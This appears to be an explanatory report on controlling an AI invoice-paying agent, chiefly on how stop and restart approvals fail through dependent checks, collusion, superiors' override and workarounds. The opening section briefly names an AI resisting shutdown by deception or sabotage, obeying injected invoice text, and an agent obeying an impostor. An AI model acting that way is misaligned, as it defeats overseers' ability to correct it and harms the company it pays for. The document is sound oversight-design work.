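AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Text in an email or a tool's output has no authority by default, so the model should not obey a fraudster who writes "resume all payments" in an invoice. The rules also forbid the model from pursuing goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

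Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine the ability of those with legitimate authority over it to correct, retrain or shut it down. If those people disagree about safety, the decision made through Anthropic's official processes prevails. Claude may object to a shutdown but should not resist one through deception or sabotage.

These rules rank people by role but do not count approvals. If a clerk types "stop" into the invoice agent's conversation and the finance director later types "carry on" there, the model may treat both as user messages and follow the more recent one. A model can also be wrong about who is giving the order, as Ash was when it obeyed an impostor. These are further reasons to enforce the restart quorum in the launching software, where the model cannot waive it.

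Products for individual users generally give one person both powers. In Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, pressing the Escape key interrupts the work, and the same user can continue it by typing another message. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent likewise let users interrupt a task, take over the browser or stop it altogether. This is convenient for someone who is watching their own agent and will bear most of the consequences of a mistake. But for an agent that pays a company's bills, the wholesaler would have to add the restart quorum itself.

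## Whether a second approver catches the first one's mistakes

If the wholesaler adds a restart quorum, the second and third approvers will be of little use unless they notice what the first one missed. Extra signatures protect much less when the approvers make the same errors. The safety consultants Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them. Hospitals and psychologists have since gathered some evidence, and much of it is discouraging.

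### What makes a check independent

Suppose the treasurer calls the supplier about the new bank details but takes the phone number from the fraudster's email. The person who answers confirms the account, and the treasurer writes to the other approvers that the supplier has confirmed and the agent can restart. The finance director sees nothing wrong with the message and signs without checking anything else, so both approvals rely on the treasurer's call.

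Hospital researchers call this a primed check, in which the second person learns the answer before looking and then tends to look for confirmation. To check independently, the finance director would need separate information, such as the supplier's number in an old contract, and should record an answer before seeing the treasurer's. The director should also be personally responsible for that answer, whatever the treasurer concluded.

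A company can easily meet one of these conditions and miss the others. Three approvers who vote in secret cannot copy each other, but reading the same faulty summary can still mislead them all. Approvers with separate evidence may only skim it if nobody will ever know which of them overlooked the fault.

A second person helps most with slips such as misreading a digit, because two people seldom make the same one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible text, which can mislead both people. The fraudster's email is an outside cause, so a second approver will probably catch the fraud only by checking a source other than the email.

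### Double-checking medicines

Between April and September 2016, observers in a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For 3,563 of these doses, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the medicine independently and told nurses not to share details beforehand. Nurses almost always called a colleague over, but they checked independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse told the other at least one of the details to be checked.

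A reviewer then looked for errors, meaning any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. Where double-checking was compulsory, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group contained only 231 doses, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses did so few.

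Double-checking looked more useful when nurses chose it. Among 1,577 doses for which a second check was optional, nurses asked for one on 416. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so perhaps they asked when they had a particular doubt, which gave the colleague something to look for. They were also less likely to be doing two things at once, and may have had more time. If having a particular doubt made the checks more useful, the clerk's written reason for stopping the invoice agent could help the approvers more than an extra signature would.

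Other hospital studies don't settle the matter. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 and rated three as good. One, covering 1,058 doses in Finland, found that double-checked doses had much lower odds of an error. The second reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among the pairs told to double-check, one in three noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the other pairs. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not they are told to double-check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

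The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation that recommends independent double-checks for selected medicines, disputes the reviewers' conclusion. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP agrees that good studies are scarce but still favours judicious use of the checks. Neither position gives much support to requiring a second signature on everything. The simulation offers some support for checking independently, because pairs who did so found both planted errors more often than pairs who primed each other.

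A railway study had similar results. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People also did better at matching one item against another than at tasks that required analysis. So even if they work separately, the wholesaler's approvers will probably be less reliable at deciding whether a repair would stop the next fraud, which takes analysis, than at matching an account number against an old contract.

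Two people can also discuss a mistake without recognising it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to intercept 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step and neither recognised the error.

The wholesaler does have one advantage over a hospital, which is more time for each check. The Sydney nurses' double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes, and the hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so their shortcuts are understandable. Approvers who handle a dozen restarts a year can spend an hour on each, although they will also have less practice.

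### Less effort when somebody else is watching

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Researchers in Berlin studied this with a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Participants had several jobs at once, including monitoring an automatic system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two sets of readings. Some worked alone, and others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system.

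In one such experiment, run by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007, people who believed they had a partner checked less often and were more likely to miss failures, according to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Cymek, Jahn and Manzey then measured what pairs achieved together. Their 36 participants saw 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

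If both partners had checked as often as the lone workers, and had independently chosen which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed about half of the coverage a second person could have added. The automatic system never failed in this experiment, so the figures measure effort and don't directly measure faults caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two later experiments in which failures did occur. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards performed about as well as those working alone, and two of them together did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel,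 2013) reports an earlier experiment with 46 people, in which the prospect of individual feedback also reduced loafing.

These participants, many of them students, had nothing at stake. A treasurer who might lose the company £50,000 has more reason to concentrate, but also has other work to do. The results also matter when any one person can stop the agent. If each of the wholesaler's five operators is a quarter less likely to act because four colleagues are also watching, each one's chance of noticing and stopping a danger falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance that at least one acts falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

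Loafing can also be invisible. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images but missed five defects in the last 80. Participants had to move a small window over each image to see any part of it clearly, so the researchers could record how much they searched and for how long.

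Both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and both reported working hard. But people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group looked without paying full attention. Practice could also explain the difference, because the lone workers had spent the first three-quarters of the session looking for defects without help. With only 42 people in the analysis, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance in a two-sided test. Still, if a log shows that an approver had the evidence open for ten minutes, the wholesaler should not treat that as proof of a careful check.

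### How extra checkers can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He reasoned that extra people or parts can introduce a shared cause of failure, and that each person may do less because others are there. Organisations may also feel so well protected that they take greater risks, as the wholesaler would if it raised the agent's payment limit because three people now approve every restart.

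Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe Sagan's example, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Suppose a lone checker catches 90% of errors, and each added checker lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people, each catching 75%, together catch about 94%. Three also catch about 94%, four catch 91%, and five catch only 83%, fewer than the lone checker.

The 15-point drop is an assumption, but people in the 2016 experiment checked 78% of diagnoses when working alone and 59% when working with a partner, a drop of 19 points. No experiment described here tested groups of four or five, and pairs did no worse than individuals, so the evidence supports only the milder part of Sagan's argument, that extra checkers may add very little.

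Engineers in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes, adjust for this dependence between a worker and a checker. A widely used method comes from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the American nuclear regulator in 1983. If N is the probability that the second person errs when working alone, the handbook gives five formulas for the probability that they err after the first person has erred. The table applies them to approvers who each pass 20% of unsafe restarts. The examples are only illustrations, since an analyst has to judge which level of dependence fits.

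| Dependence | Example at the wholesaler | Formula | Second approver repeats the mistake | Both approve wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Separate evidence and hidden votes | N | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Low | Separate evidence, but the first vote is visible | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | Same logs, read separately | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| High | Second approver reads the first one's conclusion before the logs | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
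| Complete | Second approver signs because the first one did | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

These formulas start from a mistake that somebody has already made, whereas the beta factor divides errors into shared and independent ones. They also show why a better checker may not help much. Under high dependence, replacing the second approver with someone who errs 2% of the time when working alone lowers the chance of a repeated mistake from 0.60 to 0.51. Keeping the original second approver but reducing the dependence to low cuts it to 0.24. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures, because the formulas rest more on expert judgement than on measurement.

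The handbook also estimates that someone who checks a routine task against written material misses about one error in ten, while someone who takes part actively, for instance by making a special measurement, misses about one in a hundred. A second checker of a routine task misses half, and the handbook counts no benefit from any checker after that. Restarting the agent is not routine, but if the contractor makes a repair and three approvers only read about it, the third may similarly add nothing.

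### Two mistakes at Citigroup

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had handled the payment under what the bank called a six-eye procedure: a contractor entered it, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager approved it.

According to the trial court's 2021 judgment, the staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by changing three fields in the bank's software. The first contractor changed only one. The other two people also believed one was enough, so they looked at the wrong settings and saw what they expected. The screen showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

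Three people had passed the payment before staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, after the bank had spent two years in litigation.

The three approvers had different roles and worked in two countries, but they shared a belief about how the software worked. A fourth approver with the same belief would probably have signed as well. Someone who knew nothing about the three fields but compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have seen that the payment was more than a hundred times too large.

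In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. An employee had used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was already filled with zeros, and had not deleted them. A second employee, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error. About 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry some hours later, and no money left the bank.

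The Revlon case also involved a third person, so having one doesn't by itself explain why the $81 trillion error was caught. The employee who caught it was looking at balances, while the two who missed it had dealt with the entry itself. The bank also had time to act because the credit was still inside its own books. The wholesaler's plan to hold each payment until the evening after a restart would give its second clerk a similar opportunity.

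Both cases became public because the checks failed. They show how several people can miss an enormous error, but not how many ordinary errors the same checks catch.

### What a third approver should add

At the wholesaler, the treasurer calls the supplier, and the security engineer reads the logs and tests the repair. If the finance director only reads their reports, the third signature comes close to what the handbook calls high or complete dependence. The director could instead compare last month's bank statement with the suppliers' earlier account details. This takes no knowledge of AI and might reveal a second false account that the other two weren't looking for.

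The approval page can protect this separation. It should give each approver a question to answer and a place to record what they examined, and hide all the answers until everyone has finished. Hiding the answers also limits deference. Koyama and colleagues note that a junior nurse may not correct a senior colleague's error. A security engineer may be equally reluctant to contradict a finance director who has already voted yes. The system cannot hide who the other approvers are, so their answers will not be fully independent.

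Bostrom and colleagues advise people to talk before acting alone. Approvers should talk too, but only after each has recorded an answer. If the treasurer writes that the supplier confirmed the account, and the director writes that the account does not match last year's payments, they can see from the disagreement where to look. Had they talked first, the director might have assumed that the supplier had changed banks and not looked further.

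Individual feedback is harder to provide, because wrongful restarts should be rare and the wholesaler may not discover them for months. The wholesaler could run a few practice cases a year with a known fault in the evidence, and tell each approver privately what they found and missed. It could also use the results to replace the assumed 0.2 error rate with a measured one, and to see whether the approvers tend to miss the same faults. If two approvers miss the same faults every time, the wholesaler should change what one of them looks at before it adds a fourth approver.

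A third approver adds only delay if they have no separate evidence, cannot understand the evidence available, or will sign because the other two have. If all three must agree, one absent approver can hold up a sound restart.

Software is better than another person at checking exact facts. A rule that blocked any payment far above the interest due could have stopped the Revlon transfer, and a limit on credit size could have stopped the $81 trillion credit. The wholesaler's launch software could block the agent from starting while the disputed account number is still in the supplier database. The approvers could then spend their time on things that no simple rule can check, such as whether the agent would accept a fraud worded differently.

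## Collusion between approvers and override by superiors

Separate evidence helps only if approvers act on what they find. All three of the wholesaler's approvers may know that the false account number is still in the supplier database and restart the invoice agent anyway, because someone has offered them a reward or a superior has told them to.

### How a quorum becomes a bargain

Suppose the manager who owns the agent will earn a £5,000 bonus if the wholesaler pays every invoice on time this quarter. (All figures in this example are assumed.) If the manager could restart the agent alone, only conscience and fear of discovery would deter an unsafe restart. Under a quorum, the manager also needs accomplices. An approver who knowingly signs for an unsafe restart might run a 5% risk of losing a job worth £40,000. The expected loss is £2,000, so the manager would have to offer a bribe of at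 least that much. Bribing one or two approvers could still leave the manager with a profit, but bribing three would cost at least £6,000, more than the bonus.

The manager also takes a risk with each offer. If each approver independently has a 0.3 probability of reporting an improper offer, the probability that nobody reports one is 0.7 with one approver and 0.34 with three.

Some approvers need little persuading, however. Let c be an approver's expected loss from signing, b their own gain from the restart, and r what refusing would cost them. If k approvers are all in this position, the manager's gain G is large enough to buy every signature when

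G > k × (c − b − r)

Approvers who share the on-time bonus have a higher b, and approvers whose promotion depends on the manager have a higher r. If b and r are each worth £1,000, the price of a signature drops to zero, and ten signatures cost the manager no more than three. Repeated dealings also make the bargain easier. No court will enforce a corrupt promise, but colleagues who approve each other's requests every month can repay favours without exchanging money, and can stop helping anyone who breaks a promise.

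Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this kind of bargain in an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner sees how much the worker produces, but not whether the worker tried hard or the job was easy. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job was easy and can show it to the owner or hide it, but cannot forge it. If the proof stays hidden, the worker collects extra pay for little effort, and will share it with the supervisor in return for silence. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. The owner can also offer the worker less extra pay, which leaves less to share.

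Reducing the stake is the easier solution for the wholesaler. It could exclude invoices that fell due while the agent was stopped when it calculates the manager's bonus. Paying approvers to refuse would be a mistake, because they would also refuse sound restarts. Tirole's supervisor earns the reward only by producing proof, so a company that wants to reward approvers should reward them for evidence that a danger remains.

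### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys investigators about frauds that people commit against their own employers. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The table compares these cases with those in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

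| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,921 | 2,402 |
| Share with two or more perpetrators | 54% | 49% |
| Median loss, one perpetrator | $75,000 | $55,000 |
| Median loss, two perpetrators | $135,000 | $125,000 |
| Median loss, three or more perpetrators | $329,000 | $324,000 |
| Share with override of existing controls as the main weakness | 19% | 19% |

In the 2026 edition, frauds by three or more people cost almost six times as much as frauds by one. ACFE suggests that several people can get around controls more easily. But larger frauds may also need more people, since it takes more people to empty a warehouse than to pad an expense claim. ACFE asks each investigator for their largest case, so if collusive frauds tend to be large, its figures may also overstate how common collusion is.

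The survey gives no rate of collusion per controlled transaction, because it leaves out payments that two people approved honestly, offers to collude that an approver refused, and undiscovered conspiracies. A two-person rule that stopped every lone fraudster would raise the share of collusive cases to 100%, even if it prevented nearly all fraud. Accomplices were also often outsiders, with suppliers making up 29% of them and customers 11%, compared with 48% for other employees. A clerk who splits the proceeds of inflated invoices with a supplier has not necessarily corrupted a second approver.

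Override may have contributed to more than 19% of cases, because each investigator chose only one main weakness. But the category also seems to include people who got past a control without having any authority over it, since investigators chose it for 20% of the frauds by ordinary employees, about the same share as for managers and executives. The survey's figures on rank are more useful. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but they caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees, and their frauds typically lasted 23 months instead of eight.

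### Experiments on bribery and joint lying

Laboratory experiments let researchers count the corrupt bargains that fail as well as those that succeed. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether two officials are harder to bribe than one, with 192 participants in Munich. The same people played together for ten rounds. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and an official who accepted received three times the amount sent. The official could then spend 4 units on a favour that earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24.

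In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute, after which either could veto the corrupt deal.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received as much as a lone official would, and 42% when they split the bribe. If each member had independently agreed 25% of the time, pairs would have completed about 6%.

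Schikora suggests that pairs were better at working out how to profit over ten rounds. An official gains most from a single round by keeping the bribe and doing nothing, but the briber may then stop paying. A deal counted as a failure whether the official refused the bribe or took it and cheated the briber, so part of the increase may come from pairs keeping corrupt promises more reliably. Such reliability matters less at the wholesaler, because the manager can see at once whether the agent is running.

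Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, paired the bribers instead of the officials, so two bribers had to agree before an official received anything. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when people played repeatedly. Schikora's experiment also differed in that it counted completed favours instead of bribes and let the officials talk to each other, which the two bribers could not do.

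Horten (2018), a student at the University of Passau, ran an experiment with 177 people for *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. A bribe went through only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding. Individual officials were willing to accept a bribe about as often without the chat (50%) as with it (52%), but both officials accepted 25% of bribes without the chat and 41% with it.

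The 25% is what two independent decisions would produce, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Talking seems to have made the officials agree more often without making them individually more corrupt, and pairs who chatted also rejected more bribes together. The experiment was a seminar project in which people played for snacks, so it only modestly supports communication as the explanation. Still, it is another reason to have the wholesaler's approvers record their answers before they talk, although the approval page can't stop them from telephoning each other.

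The dice game in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) is closer to maker-checker. The first player rolls a die in private and reports the number, then the second player does the same. If the numbers match, each player receives that number of euros, and otherwise neither gets anything. The second player can therefore earn money for both by repeating the first one's number, whatever the die shows. Honest players would match about one time in six. The pairs in the study reported matches roughly five times as often, and 48% more often than people who rolled both times alone. Pairs lied less when the partners' profits were not aligned. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues later repeated the version with equal profits and found a similar but smaller effect.

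*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 10,923 people in 123 experimental conditions. Groups lied more when financial incentives were high and when the lie harmed no third party. People also lied more when their partners did, and lying increased over repeated rounds. If the same holds for approvers, a panel that works together for years could become less honest. However, 78% of the decisions in the analysis came from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's dice game, and none of the tasks punished lying. The research blog Data Colada has also argued, about an earlier analysis of dishonesty, that even studies with similar designs can be too different to average.

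In an early bribery experiment, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) found that a small chance of exclusion without pay significantly reduced corruption, while harm to other people had no apparent effect. Leib and colleagues, however, found less lying when third parties suffered. A company can remind approvers of the harm a wrongful restart might do, but it should probably rely more on making collusion easy to discover.

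### The Punjab National Bank fraud

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai. For several years, staff there had issued guarantees for companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, who have denied wrongdoing. Foreign branches of other Indian banks relied on these guarantees to lend the companies money. The bank said the Mumbai staff had not taken security for the guarantees or recorded them in its main ledger, as they should have.

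The guarantees went out over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. Under a maker-checker rule, one employee was supposed to enter each message and another to approve it. Investigators accused a deputy manager and a junior colleague of issuing the guarantees together. Two people who cooperate can meet every requirement of such a rule, and the banks that received the messages saw nothing wrong with the authorisation.

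Comparing the messages with the ledger would have revealed the missing entries, but the bank had not linked the two systems. India's central bank said it had warned banks about this kind of misuse at least three times since August 2016.

The deputy manager held the same post for about seven years before retiring in 2017. When the companies asked for new guarantees in January 2018, the branch demanded full cash security. The companies objected that they had never needed it before, so staff looked for the earlier guarantees in the ledger and found no record of them. Rotating the deputy manager to another post years earlier might have exposed the fraud in the same way.

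At the wholesaler, two dishonest approvers could likewise authorize a valid restart. The company therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on their signatures. Software could compare each payment with an invoice and with the supplier's earlier bank details, and send any mismatch to someone outside the quorum.

### When a superior wants the agent running

The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to treat management override as a risk in every organisation. Approvers have to agree among themselves to collude, but a superior can often get the same signatures by ordering them to sign.

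In 2000, senior finance executives at the American telecoms company WorldCom told accounting staff to make entries that hid $828 million of costs. Some of the staff objected and thought about resigning, but they made the entries and kept making false ones in later quarters. Several people at different levels knew the entries were wrong, but all of them ultimately answered to the same finance chief. The company's internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002. The finance chief asked the head of internal audit to postpone the work, but she took the matter to a committee of the board.

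Suppose the wholesaler's finance director wants to restart the invoice agent because two suppliers are threatening to stop deliveries. The director is one of the three approvers, and the treasurer reports to the director. Assume the danger remains, the director will certainly vote yes, an approver who reports to the director gives in with probability 0.8, and anyone else wrongly approves with the usual probability of 0.2. The next table shows how likely a wrongful restart is with different approvers.

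| Who votes | All three must agree | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Director, treasurer and security engineer, with only the treasurer reporting to the director | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| The same three, with the engineer also reporting to the director | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Treasurer, engineer and outside accountant, with only the treasurer reporting to the director | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Three people who do not report to the director | 0.01 | 0.10 |

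If any two of the three approvers can authorize a restart, a determined director needs only one subordinate to agree. Requiring all three lowers the risk from 0.84 to 0.16 as long as the engineer stays independent, and also removing the director's vote lowers it to 0.03. Without a vote, the director can still request a restart and supply evidence, as the agent's owner can.

With enough authority, the director could get around the vote by replacing a reluctant approver, reducing the quorum to one, describing the restart as minor, or telling a contractor to launch a copy of the agent. The launching software should therefore require at least as many approvals to change the restart rule as to restart the agent, and should delay the change by a day or two. The director should not hold an administrator's password that can bypass the software.

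Some superiors avoid giving an order. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which top managers knowingly ignored a fraudulent method of making the cars appear cleaner. A finance director might say, "I don't need the details, just have it running by Monday." If the restart later causes a loss, the log will show three approvals but not the pressure. The wholesaler can make such pressure harder to hide by having approvers record any contact from a superior about the restart, including a question about how long it will take.

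An executive who wants the agent running may be right. The approvers could be too cautious, or a hospital supplier might need a payment before it will deliver. The company could let the executive order an emergency restart openly, in their own name, for a short list of payments. This is better than pressing the approvers to sign, because their approvals still mean that three people judged the restart safe. If executives use the emergency route every month, the restart rule is probably too slow and the company should change it.

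### Rotating and choosing approvers

Rotation breaks up the long relationships in which people exchange favours. In the 2026 survey, organisations that rotated jobs or required staff to take holidays had a median fraud loss of $65,000 and a median fraud duration of eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for those that did neither. Organisations that rotate staff probably have other good controls too, so these figures don't show that rotation caused the difference. The Punjab National Bank case suggests that rotation could help by bringing in a newcomer who doesn't know which questions to avoid.

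New approvers know less about the agent, so the wholesaler could replace only one each year, which would always leave two experienced people. It could also require every approver to take two consecutive weeks of holiday while a deputy handles their cases.

Random selection makes it harder to know whom to bribe. If the wholesaler drew three approvers from its five operators for each restart, a group of three colluders would have a one in ten chance of filling the panel. With a pool of nine, the chance would be one in 84. But if the manager could force a new draw by withdrawing the request, the colluders would have about a 65% chance of filling at least one panel in ten draws from the pool of five. The same panel should therefore keep the case until it decides.

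A purely random panel might also contain nobody who can read the logs. The company could instead draw one approver at random from each of three lists, such as finance, security and outside advisers. This would do little to prevent collusion if each list had only two qualified people, because someone could approach both in advance.

Outside approvers may depend on the finance director for work, though not for promotion. If the director can replace the outside accountant after one refusal, the accountant has almost as much reason to give in as the treasurer does. The owners or the board should appoint the accountant for a fixed term and set the fee. Outsiders can also be dishonest. In ACFE's 2026 cases, median losses were higher when the accomplices were suppliers or customers than when they were other employees.

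### Protecting refusals and reporting overrides

An approver needs to be able to refuse without suffering for it. A secret ballot does little to protect approvers on a small panel. Suppose the director sits on a panel of three and votes yes, but the panel rejects the restart. The director then knows that at least one of the other two refused if approval had to be unanimous, or that both did if two votes were enough. Keeping the director off the panel makes individual votes harder to work out, and a larger panel helps more.

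Complete secrecy would also remove the individual responsibility that makes people check carefully. The wholesaler could let the outside accountant see who voted for what, but show managers only the result and the evidence. For a year after an approver's refusal, it should also require a second person, from outside the finance department, to agree before anyone dismisses, demotes or transfers that approver.

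People who have already colluded also need a way out. Margarita Leib, who led the 2021 analysis, recommends forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing and acting on "early signs" of dishonesty. The first accomplice to report would then have less to lose, so accomplices would have less reason to trust each other. Tips helped uncover 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

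Automatic reporting, unlike protection for refusals, does not depend on an approver having the courage to refuse. Whenever someone uses the emergency route, changes the list of approvers or starts the agent without the required votes, the launching software could immediately notify the outside accountant and the chair of the board. The message should go out before the agent starts, and nobody in the finance department should be able to turn off these notifications.

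Reporting works only if the recipient is independent and acts on the report. Executives often face lighter discipline than their staff. In ACFE's 2026 cases, organisations dismissed 52% of the owners and executives who committed fraud, compared with 75% of the employees. 12% of the owners and executives received no punishment, compared with 2% of the employees. The accountant should therefore have the authority to stop the agent, and the board should have to record its response to every override.

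The single-person stop is another defence. A corrupt group that has obtained three approvals can keep the agent running only if no other operator stops it. If the two clerks are notified of each restart, and each has the usual 0.4 chance of noticing the danger and acting, there is a 64% chance that at least one stops the agent again. If fear of the finance director cuts each clerk's chance to 0.1, the 64% falls to 19%. The clerks therefore need the same protection for stopping the agent as the approvers need for refusing to restart it.

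## Workarounds and routine approval

Suppose a clerk stops the invoice agent on Monday while the treasurer is travelling, and by Wednesday sixty suppliers are waiting for their money. The contractor still has a copy of the program on a test server, and the other clerk asks the contractor to switch it on "just for the urgent ones". The staff bypass the quorum because it blocks work they have to do, not because anyone has bribed them or a superior has ordered it. The copy will probably pay the right suppliers, which makes the same request easier to make next time.

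### Barcode checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging before giving a dose. A computer compares both with the prescription and warns of a mismatch. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five American hospitals and found 15 kinds of workaround (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). Nurses stuck copies of wristband barcodes on doorjambs and carts, or carried them on belt rings, so that they could scan the copies without going to the patient's bed. When the software required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, that nurse sometimes did so without looking at the drug.

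The researchers counted 31 causes, many of them mundane, such as chewed or soaked wristbands, smudged labels, dead batteries, and computer carts that didn't fit through the door. In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the check for 31,772 of 307,698 doses, or 10.3%. That figure leaves out the copied barcodes because it comes from the system's log, which records a scan of a barcode on a doorjamb the same way as a scan of a wristband.

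Observers can catch workarounds that a log doesn't record. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses used at least one workaround for 3,633 of 5,793 doses, or 62.7%. Often they didn't scan at all, or the patient had no wristband. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, while the nurses' experience made no significant difference. Staff shortages therefore seem to explain more of the workarounds than ignorance of the rules does.

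Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues had analysed the same doses earlier, in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). They found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. The workarounds probably didn't cause all of the difference, because most of the errors were missed doses, and an overstretched nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to miss a dose.

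At the wholesaler, a pile of unpaid invoices creates the same kind of pressure as a crowded ward. The pressure to bypass the quorum grows each day the agent is off, so staff who follow a restart rule after a two-hour pause may ignore it after two days.

### Why override rates cannot be averaged

Doctors who prescribe two drugs that may interact badly get an on-screen alert, which they can override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. The combined override rate was 79.8%, and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

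A high override rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%. Their most common reason was that they would monitor the patient, which may be the right response. The rate was lower in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, where doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%, about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Emergency doctors overrode 3 of 75 and rheumatologists 64 of 112, so even the rate for the same type of alert depends on who receives it.

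Another review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 articles and found an average override rate of 90%. It also reports an I² of 100%, which suggests that almost all of the variation between studies reflects real differences instead of chance. The average therefore depends mainly on which hospitals happened to publish a study.

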